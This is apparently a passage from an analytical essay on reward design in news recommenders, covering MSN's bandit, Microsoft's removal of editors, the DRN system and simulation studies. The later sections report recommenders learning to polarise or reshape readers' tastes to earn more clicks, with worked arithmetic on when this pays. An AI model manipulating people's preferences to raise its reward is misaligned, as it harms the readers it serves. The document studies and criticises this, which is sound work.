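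Choosing a bandit also limits which rewards make sense. In a 2017 Microsoft post, Agarwal and Langford explain that a contextual bandit doesn't have to divide credit for a later result among many past actions, because it assumes that each action's reward contains all the relevant feedback about that action. This assumption is reasonable when consecutive requests come from different readers, but less so when the same reader comes back every day for a year. In tutorial slides, Langford says that multistep reinforcement learning has the right signal and contextual bandits have only a "rightish" one. He recommends bandits for problems like this because they can adapt to a changing world and learn from data that a site gets for free.

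### The 25% lift

Before the launch, MSN ran A/B tests of the service against the order its editors had chosen. The service raised the click-through rate by more than 25% over two weeks on one segment of the homepage, the Slate, and by 5.3% on another, the Panel. Agarwal and colleagues consider the smaller gain more significant because the Panel gets ten times as much traffic.

The larger figure was the one repeated elsewhere. The paper's abstract and Microsoft's project page, *Multiworld Testing*, both report a 25% lift in clicks, and Agarwal and Langford's post reports a 26% rise on MSN.com. These figures appear to come from the Slate. If the two segments had started with the same click rate, the lift across both would have been only about 7%. Accounts of the launch also differ. The abstract and project page describe the service as handling all of MSN's traffic, while the paper's account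 of the deployment describes it as the default for all logged-in users.

The editors' order had beaten all of MSN's previous attempts at machine learning, and in that respect it was a demanding baseline. The designers attribute such failures to most projects concentrating on training and deploying a model while neglecting exploration and logging. Langford also argues against supervised learning for news, because nobody can supply the right answer to whether a story about Ukraine will interest a particular reader, and any model soon goes out of date.

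Errors in the data can do as much harm. In the worst of the designers' simulations, the training data accidentally included a feature that identified the chosen story, and the policy's estimated performance was wrong by a factor of 8.7. The designers had also seen such errors in practice, but the simulations don't show which error, if any, caused MSN's earlier failures.

In another respect, the program had a large advantage on the measure MSN used. It was built to get clicks from each reader, while the editors gave every reader the same order and presumably had aims besides clicks. When Agarwal and colleagues replayed a day of MSN's data, the learned policy took about 65,000 requests, or roughly a minute at 1,000 requests a second, to overtake one that always showed the editors' first choice. It finished the day 42% ahead.

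MSN also checked whether the extra clicks led to fewer later visits. Sessions per reader and average session length held steady or rose, and Agarwal and colleagues concluded that clicks were aligned with longer-term goals in this case. This is useful evidence that a click reward does not soon drive readers away. But both measures track engagement, and neither would show a drift towards lighter stories that readers enjoyed. Editors had also approved every story the program could show, so the result applies to a click reward with that safeguard.

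### Microsoft cuts the editors

At the end of May 2020, Microsoft decided to end its contract with PA Media, the British news agency whose staff maintained the homepages of MSN and the Edge browser. About 27 people there were to lose their jobs, according to *Microsoft sacks journalists to replace them with robots*, a *Guardian* report in The Irish Times. Their work covered nearly everything that editorial quality means for a page: they chose among other publishers' stories rather than writing their own, rewrote unclear headlines, aimed for a spread of political opinion, kept out violent material and untrustworthy stories, and looked for good work from small outlets.

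The BBC's *MSN replacing some journalists with robots* (2020), citing the *Seattle Times*, reported that around 50 contract producers would lose their jobs and that a team of full-time journalists would stay. Baker's *Microsoft jettisons dozens of full-time MSN jobs in favor of artificial intelligence* reported that six weeks later Microsoft also cut dozens of the full-time staff, many of them senior. Microsoft described the first round as part of a regular evaluation of its business. One departing contractor quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft to replace journalists with AI* said the work had already been "semi-automated for a few months".

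Clicks had influenced the order of stories for logged-in MSN readers since 2016, although Microsoft later told CNN that it began moving to an algorithmically personalised feed in 2020. The bigger change in 2020 was that software took over work that had determined which stories could appear at all.

### What went wrong afterwards

Soon afterwards, in June 2020, MSN illustrated a story about racism with a photograph of the wrong member of the band Little Mix. The most serious complaints came in 2023, in a CNN investigation by O'Sullivan and Gordon, *How Microsoft is making a mess of the news after replacing staff*. They reported that MSN had employed more than 800 editors in 2018 and that Microsoft refused to say how many remained.

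The errors came from different parts of the system, and only some of them have anything to do with ranking.

| Date | What readers saw | Where the fault probably lay |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | The wrong singer's photograph on a story about racism | Picture selection |
| August 2023 | A false story that President Biden fell asleep during a silence for wildfire victims | Filtering, and ranking if the feed promoted it |
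| September 2023 | A headline calling a basketball player who had just died "useless" | Filtering |
| October 2023 | A false story that a San Francisco politician had resigned | Filtering, and ranking if the feed promoted it |
| October 2023 | A poll asking readers to guess why a young woman had died | Generated content |

The poll appeared beside a *Guardian* article about the death of Lilie James in Sydney and offered murder, accident or suicide as answers. The article was sound, and the poll could have caused harm even if the ranking had been faultless. Anna Bateson, the chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, told Microsoft in a letter that the poll had damaged the paper's reputation and might distress the family. She added that the *Guardian* had already asked Microsoft not to apply experimental generative AI to its journalism. Microsoft said it would switch off all polls on news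 articles and investigate the cause.

In a statement that appears in People Matters' *Another failed attempt of AI replacing humans*, Microsoft also explained the photograph, saying it had been testing a feature that chose an alternative image from the original article's page. A better ranking reward would not have prevented either mistake.

The false stories are more relevant to the choice of reward. Some came from obscure websites, and former MSN editors told O'Sullivan and Gordon that such stories would not have featured prominently without AI. The former editors have reason to think well of their own work, but their account is plausible. Microsoft acknowledged a "recent issue of low quality articles contributed to the feed" and said it was working with its content partners to make sure they met its standards. In that reply, Microsoft attributed the problem to the articles entering the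 feed and did not address how the feed ranked them.

None of these reports ties the errors to the 2016 bandit. DeepLearning.AI's note *algorithms choose the news* reports that by 2020 Microsoft also had NPA, a news recommendation model trained on clicks, and a system that paired photographs with articles. The reports don't establish which system ranked MSN's feed in 2023 or what reward it used.

A system with the 2016 settings could promote a false story that got into its pool, because a lurid falsehood might well get a high click rate. Even a false story that nobody clicked would keep appearing, because the system makes a third of its choices at random. With 20 stories in the pool and 1,000 requests a second, it would fill the top slot about 1,000 times a minute. Random choice on that scale was harmless in 2016 because editors had picked every story on the list. A company that removes the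 editors therefore loses its safeguard against bad stories that get many clicks, and its random choices can also do harm.

### Publishers write for the feed

The pool also changes when publishers learn what does well in it. Adam Cailler, a senior reporter at the British tabloid the *Daily Star*, works full-time on stories for MSN, according to Brooker's 2026 *Press Gazette* report, *Daily Star became a hit on MSN by tailoring content*. He watches what does well there over 24 hours, adapts the paper's stories and commissions new ones for that audience. MSN shares advertising revenue with publishers and has become one of the biggest sources of online advertising revenue for Reach, the *Star*'s owner. On some days the paper gets more page views on MSN than on its own site.

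Cailler adapts to MSN's filters as well as to its audience. MSN blocks sex, swearing and bare skin, so the *Star* withholds its sex column and has built a button that hides an article from the portal. The filters may reject a story one day and accept it the next, and they block anything about the comedian Paddy McGuinness because of his first name. The *Star* also changed its layout to three paragraphs followed by an image, to suit MSN's ad placement.

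Subjects that do well include politics, crime, retail, aliens, royalty and what Cailler calls "weird murders". One of his biggest successes was a story about an alleged body double of Vladimir Putin, a conspiracy theory that came from an anonymous Telegram account. The *Star* had run versions of it for years, and brought it back to see how it would do on MSN. A filter that can detect swear words let the story through despite its poor sourcing, and it got nearly a million page views.

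This is one reporter's account of one tabloid, and it doesn't show how MSN ranks stories now. MSN pays publishers for page views, so they would have a reason to chase them under almost any ranking. The *Star* was also publishing more hard news and less racy material over the same period, as part of a wider redesign. But Cailler's job is good evidence that publishers will assign staff to find out what a feed rewards and blocks.

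That makes the effects of a reward harder to predict. Inverse propensity scoring can estimate how many clicks a new policy would have got from last month's readers and stories, but not which stories publishers would have written under that policy.

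## The DRN experiment: adding return visits to the reward

MSN's program waited ten minutes for a click, so it could not learn from whether a reader came back the next morning. In *DRN*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built a system designed to learn from both clicks and return visits, and ran it for a month in an unnamed commercial news app. Unlike the bandits at Yahoo and MSN, it considers future rewards when recommending articles, and its reward includes a score for how often the reader uses the app.

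The app also seems to have lacked a safeguard that Yahoo and MSN had, which was editors who chose the pool of stories. Zheng and colleagues mention none, and the month's data covers 157,088 stories, more than 5,000 a day. Scoring them all at two minutes each would have taken 22 full-time editors. The program's data on each story included its provider, category, the names in it and recent click counts, but no score for accuracy or importance.

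### Estimating what a story will lead to

The Q-function, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected discounted total reward if a program takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well from then on. A news app has too many new readers and stories to store a separate estimate for every pairing, so deep Q-learning uses a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a description of the reader and the story and produces an estimate, even for a pairing it was not trained on. In DRN, most of that description consists of 2,065 numbers about the stories the reader clicked over the past hour, six hours, day, week and year.

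To improve its estimates, the program needs something to compare them with. After it shows a story, receives the reward $r$ and reaches the next state $s'$, it computes a target:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s', a^*;\,W'), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a';\,W)$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are two sets of parameters for the same network. The program uses $W$ to pick the most promising next story, $a^*$, and $W'$ to estimate that story's value. It then adjusts the network to move its estimate for the story it showed towards $y$.

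This arrangement, double Q-learning, corrects a tendency to overestimate value. Suppose two possible next stories are each really worth 0.10, but one set of parameters puts them at 0.13 and 0.08. A program that used that set both to choose a story and to estimate its value would pick the first story and value it at 0.13, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high. A second set with different errors might value the same story at 0.09 or 0.11, which is closer to the true value and not always too high. The two sets swap jobs every few rounds.

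Zheng and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.4, so a click on the reader's fifth request from now counts only about 0.01 as much as a click now. The discount depends on the number of requests rather than the number of hours. If the reader closes the app now, a click on her first request tomorrow counts 0.4, but if she makes nine more requests today, it counts about 0.0001. With so short a horizon, the program in the earlier example would show the lurid story.

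### Exploring with a slightly different network

DRN explores by comparing two networks, a method known as Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent. The program copies the current network and changes each of the copy's parameters by a random amount, up to 10% in either direction. Each network produces a list of stories. To merge the lists, the program fills each position by choosing one list at random and drawing a story from it, favoring those near the top. If the reader responds better to the altered network's stories, the program moves the current network a small step towards the altered one. Otherwise it leaves the current network unchanged.

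An altered network mostly suggests stories that the current one nearly chose. A football fan might get a rugby report but probably not a long read on pension reform, whereas MSN's random choices could have shown her any story on the editors' list. Zheng and colleagues wanted to avoid unrelated stories because they reduced clicks, but their method is also less likely to reveal that she would have liked the pensions piece.

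Readers' clicks decide which network wins. Return visits affect only the larger update, which the program makes every hour from its stored records.

### How activeness rises and falls

Zheng and colleagues call their measure of use "activeness". Every reader starts at 0.5. The score decays at a constant rate of $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ per second, so after $t$ seconds without a visit it is

$$S(t) = S(0)\,e^{-0.000012\,t}$$

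A score of 0.5 falls to about 0.18 after 24 hours. When the reader returns, the program adds 0.32, up to a maximum score of 1. Many people in the data opened the app about once a day, so Zheng and colleagues chose these numbers to bring a daily reader's score back to 0.5 at each visit.

A reader who keeps to a regular interval settles at a steady score, which follows from the formula:

| Time between requests | Score just after each request |
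|---|---|
| 48 hours | 0.37 |
| 24 hours | 0.50 |
| 12 hours | 0.79 |
| 6 hours | 1.00 |

Any request for news counts as a return, including a second request in the same sitting. If a reader comes back after a day with a score of 0.18 and asks for news three times in five minutes, her score rises to 0.50, then 0.82, then the maximum. The score therefore measures both how much a reader uses the app in one sitting and whether she comes back.

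The reward adds a small part of this score to the click:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{click}} + \beta\, r_{\text{active}}, \qquad \beta = 0.05$$

One return raises the second term by at most 0.016, so a click is worth at least 60 returns. The term still matters more than this ratio suggests, because readers clicked only about one in every hundred stories they were shown. If a story raises the chance that the reader returns by ten percentage points, the expected gain is at most 0.0016, the same as raising the story's click rate from 1.00% to 1.16%.

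The program can read the activeness score at any moment, so it can learn without waiting for the reader's next visit. This matters because the average story in the data got its last click 4.1 hours after publication. Reading the score so early also weakens the signal, because the score decays by only about 4% in the hour after a recommendation and still mostly reflects visits the reader made before she saw the story. The network can partly allow for this, since its inputs include how much she has clicked lately, but the signal about the story itself remains faint.

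### A month with live readers

Zheng and colleagues divided the live test's 64,610 readers evenly among ten algorithms, which would give each about 6,500. Each algorithm returned 20 stories per request. Five of the ten were versions of DRN, and the table gives their click-through rates and a measure of how similar the stories each reader clicked were, based on the words in each pair of stories. A lower figure means more varied reading.

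| Version | CTR | Similarity of clicked stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base network, immediate clicks only | 0.0100 | 0.1546 |
| With future reward | 0.0111 | 0.1935 |
| With future reward and activeness | 0.0089 | 0.1713 |
| With future reward, activeness and random exploration | 0.0083 | 0.1907 |
| Full system, with exploration by two networks | 0.0113 | 0.1216 |

Planning ahead raised the click rate by 11% and made the clicked stories more alike. This may be because the most reliable way to get later clicks is to start readers on a subject they will continue with, but the table doesn't show whether this happened.

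Adding activeness then cut the click rate by a fifth. A newsroom might accept fewer clicks if readers came back more often, since the term was added because clicks miss something. To judge the result, we would need to know whether readers did come back more often. Zheng and colleagues write that the term helps to improve activeness and diversity and that they will demonstrate this later in the paper, but they then give figures for diversity and none for activeness or return visits.

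The full system has the best click rate and the most varied clicks, but it adds both activeness and two-network exploration to the version that only plans ahead. Zheng and colleagues didn't test future reward with the new exploration but without activeness. Since the exploration raised the click rate by 27% when activeness was already in the reward, it may account for all of the recovery, and a system without activeness might have done better still. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) reviewed two decades of live tests in news in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* and interpreted these results similarly, calling the full combination only slightly better than the plain deep learning network.

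Small differences in the table also deserve caution. Zheng and colleagues describe the full system's lead as significant but report no error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests. The gap between 0.0111 and 0.0113 would need about 2.2 million impressions of each version to reach two standard errors, even if every impression were independent. The impressions weren't independent, because many came from the same readers and a few readers used the app far more than the rest. The drop from 0.0111 to 0.0089 would need only about 16,000 impressions of each version, so it is much less likely to be chance.

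Zheng and colleagues tried combinations of settings, including $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the weight on return visits in the reward, and kept the combination with the best click rate. They would therefore have rejected a larger $\beta$ that brought more readers back but lowered the click rate.

The researchers had also tested the algorithms on six months of old records, and the results show how such tests can mislead. Wide & Deep, a widely used deep learning model, had the best click rate of the five rival algorithms on the records but the worst of all ten with live readers. One of the bandits went from last place on the records to the best of the rivals in the app. The click rate on the records was 0.1662 both with and without activeness. Like Yahoo's replay, these tests can't detect effects on later visits, so a developer who wants to reward return visits has to experiment on live readers.

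### The basketball story and the thunderstorm alert

Zheng and colleagues explain the value of planning ahead with an example. A reader named Mike is almost equally likely to click a thunderstorm alert and a story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Once he has read the alert, he won't need to read more about the storm, but after the basketball story he will probably read more about basketball. The program should recommend the basketball story because it leads to more reward later.

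An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the horizon. Suppose Mike clicks the alert with probability 0.11 and the basketball story with probability 0.10. The expected number of clicks on each of his next three requests is 0.02 if the program showed the alert and 0.05 if it showed the basketball story. After those three requests, the choice no longer affects expected clicks.

| Discount factor | Total for the alert | Total for the basketball story | Shown first |
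|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 | 0.100 | Alert |
| 0.4 | 0.122 | 0.131 | Basketball |
| 0.9 | 0.159 | 0.222 | Basketball |

The alert drops to second place when the discount factor rises above about 0.25, so it already ranks second at DRN's setting of 0.4. At 0.9, it would need a click probability above 0.17 to rank first, which is more than 1.5 times its actual probability.

The alert loses because it does its job. Mike reads it, brings the washing in and has no further questions. The same goes for a change of polling station, a product recall, or a clear explanation that spares the reader five muddled ones. A reward that adds up later reading treats all of these as dead ends, and it favours stories that leave something open, such as a transfer rumour or a celebrity trial. (A program that plans ahead may also find that it can earn more by changing what readers want, which researchers have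 studied in simulations.)

The activeness term might put the alert ahead if a timely warning made Mike trust the app and open it again the next day. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the basketball story leads by about 0.009, and a return adds 0.016 to the reward. Counting that gain once, the alert would have to raise the chance of a return by 55 percentage points more than the basketball story does. With $\beta$ at 0.5 instead of 0.05, it would need only 5.5 points, which a useful warning could conceivably achieve. But the basketball story could just as plausibly bring him back to see what happened next.

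The example is an illustration, and Zheng and colleagues don't report that their program demoted any real weather warning. The app showed 20 stories at a time, so an alert in second place would still be on the screen. The two stories in the example are also almost equal on clicks, and in a serious storm the alert would probably be far ahead. An app could also keep warnings out of the ranking, as Yahoo's editors did when they put breaking news straight at the top. Still, the researchers chose this example to show the system working well, and to an editor it looks like a mistake. The prediction and arithmetic in the example are correct, so the researchers and the editor would disagree about whether more reading later was worth having.

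### The case for rewarding return visits

There is still a good argument for rewarding return visits. Unlike a click, a return visit comes after the reader has read the story. An exaggerated headline still gets the click, but the reader may not come back. Zheng and colleagues make the same argument when they treat how quickly a reader returns as a sign of how satisfied she was.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) turns this assumption into a formula for recommendation systems in general. In its model, a user visits more often when the value she gets from recommendations exceeds a fixed rate of decay, and less often when it falls short. Alone, this rule would make a satisfied user's visits increase forever. The model therefore adds a quantity for interest, which runs down with heavy use, so showing her more today can reduce her visits later. The model's usefulness depends on whether people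 behave as it assumes.

Some evidence from live readers is at least consistent with the idea. Holzleitner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu, Dolan and Pedersen tested a new recommendation method on 10,000 Google News users over 34 days in 2010. Clicks on the recommended stories rose 30%, but the homepage's overall click rate didn't rise, apparently because the recommendations took clicks from other parts of the page. Visits to the site rose 14%, which the researchers interpreted as greater satisfaction. Someone looking only at the homepage's click rate would have missed this improvement. Neither the click rate nor the number of visits measures whether readers were better informed.

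Return visits are also an imperfect sign of satisfaction. People come back out of habit, because of a notification, to follow news of a war, or because a story has left them anxious. Under DRN's formula, someone who reads a good summary once each morning settles at 0.50, while someone who checks the app every six hours settles at 1.00. The second reader's higher score may reflect greater satisfaction or only worry.

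Return visits are also as hard to credit to particular stories as subscriptions are. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *PrefRec* that rewarding only the start or end of each session doesn't solve this, because it gives a program too little to learn from. Outside recommendation, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) cautions that very long-term signals such as user retention can be much harder to model than the signal it uses, which is how often people give a chat assistant's answers a "love" reaction. Across ten versions of the assistant, the model's predictions of that rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes that live tests then found.

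One compromise is to reward what people do in the minutes after a click. *HGenPush* (2026), a paper on notifications that recommend videos, reports that learning from click data alone leads to clickbait. Its reward is therefore based on the videos a person watches after opening the notification, with points added for signs of interest and subtracted for signs of dislike. A news app could similarly use reading time and further stories read. This would provide more data than return visits, and each reward would come soon after the choice being rewarded. But this reward would also bring back the thunderstorm problem, because Mike puts his phone away after reading the alert.

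### What later systems reward

Researchers who followed DRN have mostly kept some form of engagement as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) describes FeedRec, which aims for deeper browsing and quicker returns. In one set of experiments, its designers simulated 1,000 users and 5,000 items, assuming either that more varied lists always made users more likely to stay, or that variety helped up to a point and then put them off. FeedRec learned to match whichever assumption they had built in, including the moderate variety that worked best under the second. This is a fair test of whether the program can find a pattern, but it doesn't show how much variety real readers like.

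PrefRec replaces a written reward formula with comparisons. Someone chooses the better of two stretches of user history, and a second program learns a reward that agrees with those choices. The idea could suit a newsroom, since editors may find it easier to compare two readers' weeks of news than to put a number on every story. In the experiments, though, a script made the choices, picking whichever history showed larger increases in use. Xue and colleagues trained and tested the system on records from about 100,000 users of a short-video platform, not on live users. Its score for visit frequency was 55% higher than the best rival's. They also found that a method that lengthens sessions doesn't necessarily bring people back more often, so even two measures of engagement can conflict.

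Several systems reached live users. According to Holzleitner and colleagues, the system in *Integrated Ranking for News Feed with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised click-through rate by 1.58% over an existing set of complex rules. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a reinforcement learning system in Tencent News's short-video channel, and Tencent has since deployed it there and in other large services. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Integrated Recommendation* describes a system for WeChat's Top Stories feed that uses one program to choose the type of content for each position and another to choose the item. DataFunTalk's *HRL-Rec*, a summary of that work, lists its rewards as clicks, reading time, diversity and novelty. Rewarding diversity and novelty goes beyond counting what readers do, but a feed can have both without containing anything important.

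*Improving News Recommendations through Hybrid Sentiment Modelling and Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the sentiment-based system of January 2026, cites DRN as a forerunner but has much less evidence behind it. It proposes a reward based on clicks, reading time or a match with the reader's preferences. The system's developers wrote one script for a site with real reader records and another that simulates readers. The placeholder reward discussed earlier is in the simulation script. The articles came from the BBC, but no live reader saw a recommendation.

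Another 2026 system moves further from clicks by leaving them out of the reward. In *Learning User Interests via Reasoning and Distillation for Cross-Domain News Recommendation*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a person's searches, browsing and news clicks and write a list of news searches that reflect their interests, which a separate step uses to find matching articles. The model writes several lists for each person, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score combines five rewards, which measure whether the searches find closely matching articles, cover the person's interests, are specific, differ from one another and follow the required format.

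The researchers tested this system on live readers of a large commercial news service and reported consistent gains. Wizwand's *News Recommendation on Production System (online)*, a compilation of benchmark results, lists increases of 0.95% in daily users and 0.22% in click-through rate. If those figures are right, a system can slightly improve the usual measures of engagement without using any of them as its reward.

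None of the five rewards measures whether an article is accurate or important. But a second language model scores two of them, coverage and specificity, by following written instructions, and it can score far more lists than a person could read. A newsroom could write similar instructions for judging importance. Its editors would then need to check a sample of the scores against their own, and keep checking as the program learned which stories the scoring model tends to overrate.

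## Simulations of systems that change their readers or their text

A recommender rewarded for future clicks can get more of them by becoming better at finding stories a reader already likes, or by turning her into someone who clicks more. These are hard to tell apart in a click log, which doesn't show what she would have come to like under a different recommender. Several researchers have therefore used simulations, in which they set the rules for how readers change and can see how a recommender behaves under those rules. Others have used simulated readers to train programs that write the text itself.

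### Why predictable readers earn more

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated readers whose tastes affect how predictable they are. In their model, the value of an item to a reader depends on how well it matches her taste, and a number, $\beta$, sets how consistently she chooses items of higher value. Suppose a page offers equal numbers of two kinds of story, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0. She picks the kind she prefers with probability

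$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1}$$

A reader picks the story they prefer 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 4$. With the same stories, the more consistent reader gets an average value of 0.98 from each choice instead of 0.73. If the reward is that value, the program gets more reward by moving readers towards tastes that make them consistent. Carroll and colleagues give other reasons why some tastes produce more reward. There may be more content to suit them, or strong tastes may produce more engagement than weak ones.

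### When a partisan opening pays

In an invented example, a neutral story gets an average of 0.3 clicks every round. A partisan story gets only 0.2 in the first round, but it has a 50% chance of converting the reader, who then averages 0.6 clicks per round on partisan stories. If the reader doesn't convert, the program switches to neutral stories and gets 0.3 clicks per round. Conversion can happen only in the first round.

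Opening with the partisan story costs 0.1 clicks. Each later round then earns $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$ on average, a gain of 0.15. If there are only two rounds, the gain comes once, and the partisan opening pays when $0.15\gamma > 0.1$, or when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.67. If the rounds never end, it pays when

$$\frac{0.15\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.1$$

which means that $\gamma$ has to exceed 0.4.

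| Discount factor | Total with neutral opening | Total with partisan opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 4.25 |

DRN's discount factor was coincidentally also 0.4, but the threshold depends on the invented numbers. If the partisan story converted only one reader in ten, $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 0.77. The reward does not measure the conversion itself, so the program would treat a reader's new partisanship only as an increase in clicks.

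### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether a recommender would learn "user tampering" on its own. They use the term for manipulating people's opinions to get more engagement over the long term. By their definition, a program exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences.

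In the researchers' simulation, a program recommends 30 political articles, one at a time, to a single reader. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A reader consists of three probabilities, one for clicking an article from each type of source. The researchers trained the program on five such readers.

| Reader | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
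|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The program doesn't have access to these probabilities, only to the number of articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the reader clicked. The reward is 1 for each click, and $\gamma$ is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts about 97% as much as a click on the first.

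Readers change by one rule. Each time a left-wing reader receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Right-wing readers likewise become more likely to click right-wing articles after receiving left-wing ones, while centrists never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on studies by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

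Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If a program shows the strong-left reader 30 left-wing articles, she clicks on 12 of them on average. If it instead starts with seven right-wing articles, it gets only 0.7 clicks from them on average, but they raise her probability of clicking left-wing articles to 0.75. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then bring in about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

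The program used Q-learning with a separate estimate for each situation, a method that provably converges on the best policy for a problem of this kind. With left-wing readers, it spent most of the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which allowed it to identify the kind of reader. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, even though these readers seldom clicked them. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half, when the readers had become more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and recommended to the centrist the kind of articles she already liked. The same pattern appeared with four kinds of reader that were not in its training.

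Editors who control the story pool would not have prevented this harm, because it comes from the order in which the program shows the articles. In the simulation, no article has to be false or badly written. A newsroom that measured how often its readers saw opposing views would have seen good results in the second quarter.

The program learned to polarise readers because Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which polarisation was possible and increased the program's reward. In the simulation, an opposing article can harden a reader's views but never persuades her or makes her close the app, and nothing outside the session changes her mind. They accept that their model is much simpler than real polarisation and less informative about how tampering would appear in practice. It does show that an ordinary learning algorithm rewarded for clicks can learn to change readers without being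 designed to.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the program with a crude rule, similar to a bandit, that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever has had the best click rate. The rule got a similar number of clicks, and they find it worrying that training nevertheless kept converging on the policy that tampers. But the random phase would show a left-wing reader about three right-wing articles, so the rule also polarised readers, and some of its clicks came from that. A cleaner comparison would have trained the same program with the polarisation switched off, as their definition implies. The closest they come to this is the simulated centrist reader, whom no article could change.

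### A penalty for changing readers

Carroll and colleagues propose that before a site launches a new recommender, it estimate how the recommender would change its readers. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose. The model estimates a person's current tastes from her history, and a formula for how people choose uses those tastes to predict her next choice. To test a new recommender, the site lets it recommend items to the model, adds each simulated choice to the history and repeats.

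The site then needs to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad changes. They specify a few they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalise the recommender for straying far from them. One option is for the reader's tastes to stay as they were at the start. Another is for them to develop as they would have if she had received random recommendations. With the penalty, the program maximises

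$$\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

One term scores the items the reader chose by her current tastes ($u_t$), another by her initial tastes ($u_0$), and the third by the tastes she would have by now if her recommendations had been random ($u_t^{\text{rnd}}$). The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally.

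| Tastes used to score the items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Planning ahead, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Planning ahead, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead produced the most engagement, but the items readers ended up choosing were worth nothing by the tastes they had started with. The penalty largely corrected this, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is about 30%, enough for a news site to notice, and it left the planning program with less engagement than the short-sighted one without a penalty.

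These programs trained directly on the simulated readers, whose tastes the researchers could look up. A real site can't look up its readers' tastes, so the researchers also trained programs on the model they had built from past records. The penalty worked nearly as well, with scores of 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures. The model overestimated the combined score of one of the programs without a penalty, giving 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked that program below the one with the penalty.

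In the partisan-story example, the penalty makes converting the reader less rewarding but doesn't rule it out. Suppose each click probability is the story's value to the reader, and random recommendations would have left her tastes unchanged. A partisan story shown to a converted reader scores 0.6 by her current tastes and 0.2 by each of the other two sets of tastes, for a total of 1.0. A neutral story shown to an unconverted reader scores 0.9. Opening with the partisan story loses 0.3 in the first round and gains an average of 0.05 in each later round, so it raises the total discounted score only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.86. A program with $\gamma$ at 0.9 would still open with the partisan story. Preventing this at every discount factor would require the two penalty weights to add up to at least 3 instead of 2.

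### Which changes are illegitimate?

News is supposed to change people. A reader who follows a hospital scandal may come to care about hospital funding and click on stories about it for years. If the penalty uses her original tastes as the standard, it treats this change as damage. Carroll and colleagues call that standard very crude, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

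Random recommendations are a better standard, but they aren't neutral. Carroll and colleagues use them to approximate how tastes would develop if a person could see and take in everything available. But a random selection depends on what the site publishes. If it publishes 60 crime stories a day and five about the council, a reader's "natural" tastes are the ones she would develop by seeing twelve crime stories for every council story. By that standard, an editor who leads with the council story would be moving her away from her natural tastes. In the partisan example, random selection from equal numbers of neutral and partisan stories would also convert a quarter of the readers in the first round, and the penalty would treat those conversions as safe.

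Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering as making recommendations only because they change readers, so their definition needs no standard of natural development. It doesn't separate good changes from bad ones either. A program would be tampering if it got people interested in the council because interested readers click more, but not if it made them anxious by accident, even though many editors would prefer the first program.

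Rewarding the program according to a fixed model of each reader's tastes would remove its incentive to change them. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a reader became interested in politics on her own, the program would keep showing her too little of it. They suggest combining several models, each representing a different group with a stake in the recommendations. The model representing the reader's engagement would stay short-sighted. Only the others would plan ahead, and these might represent writers or society at large, though someone would still have to write a reward for society at large.

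### Bandits and real readers

The programs at Yahoo and MSN were bandits, so they were not rewarded for giving up a click now to change a reader. In the partisan example, a bandit would favour the neutral story. This is a good reason to worry less about tampering on those sites, but a bandit can still change readers by accident when it explores.

Suppose a page offers only the two stories and, as on MSN, the program chooses at random on 33% of requests. The partisan story would appear on about one request in six. If each showing had a 50% chance of converting the reader, about 92% of readers would convert within 30 requests. A bandit that used each reader's past clicks would then learn to serve partisan stories to nearly everyone. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted program also moved readers away from their original tastes, though less than the one that planned ahead.

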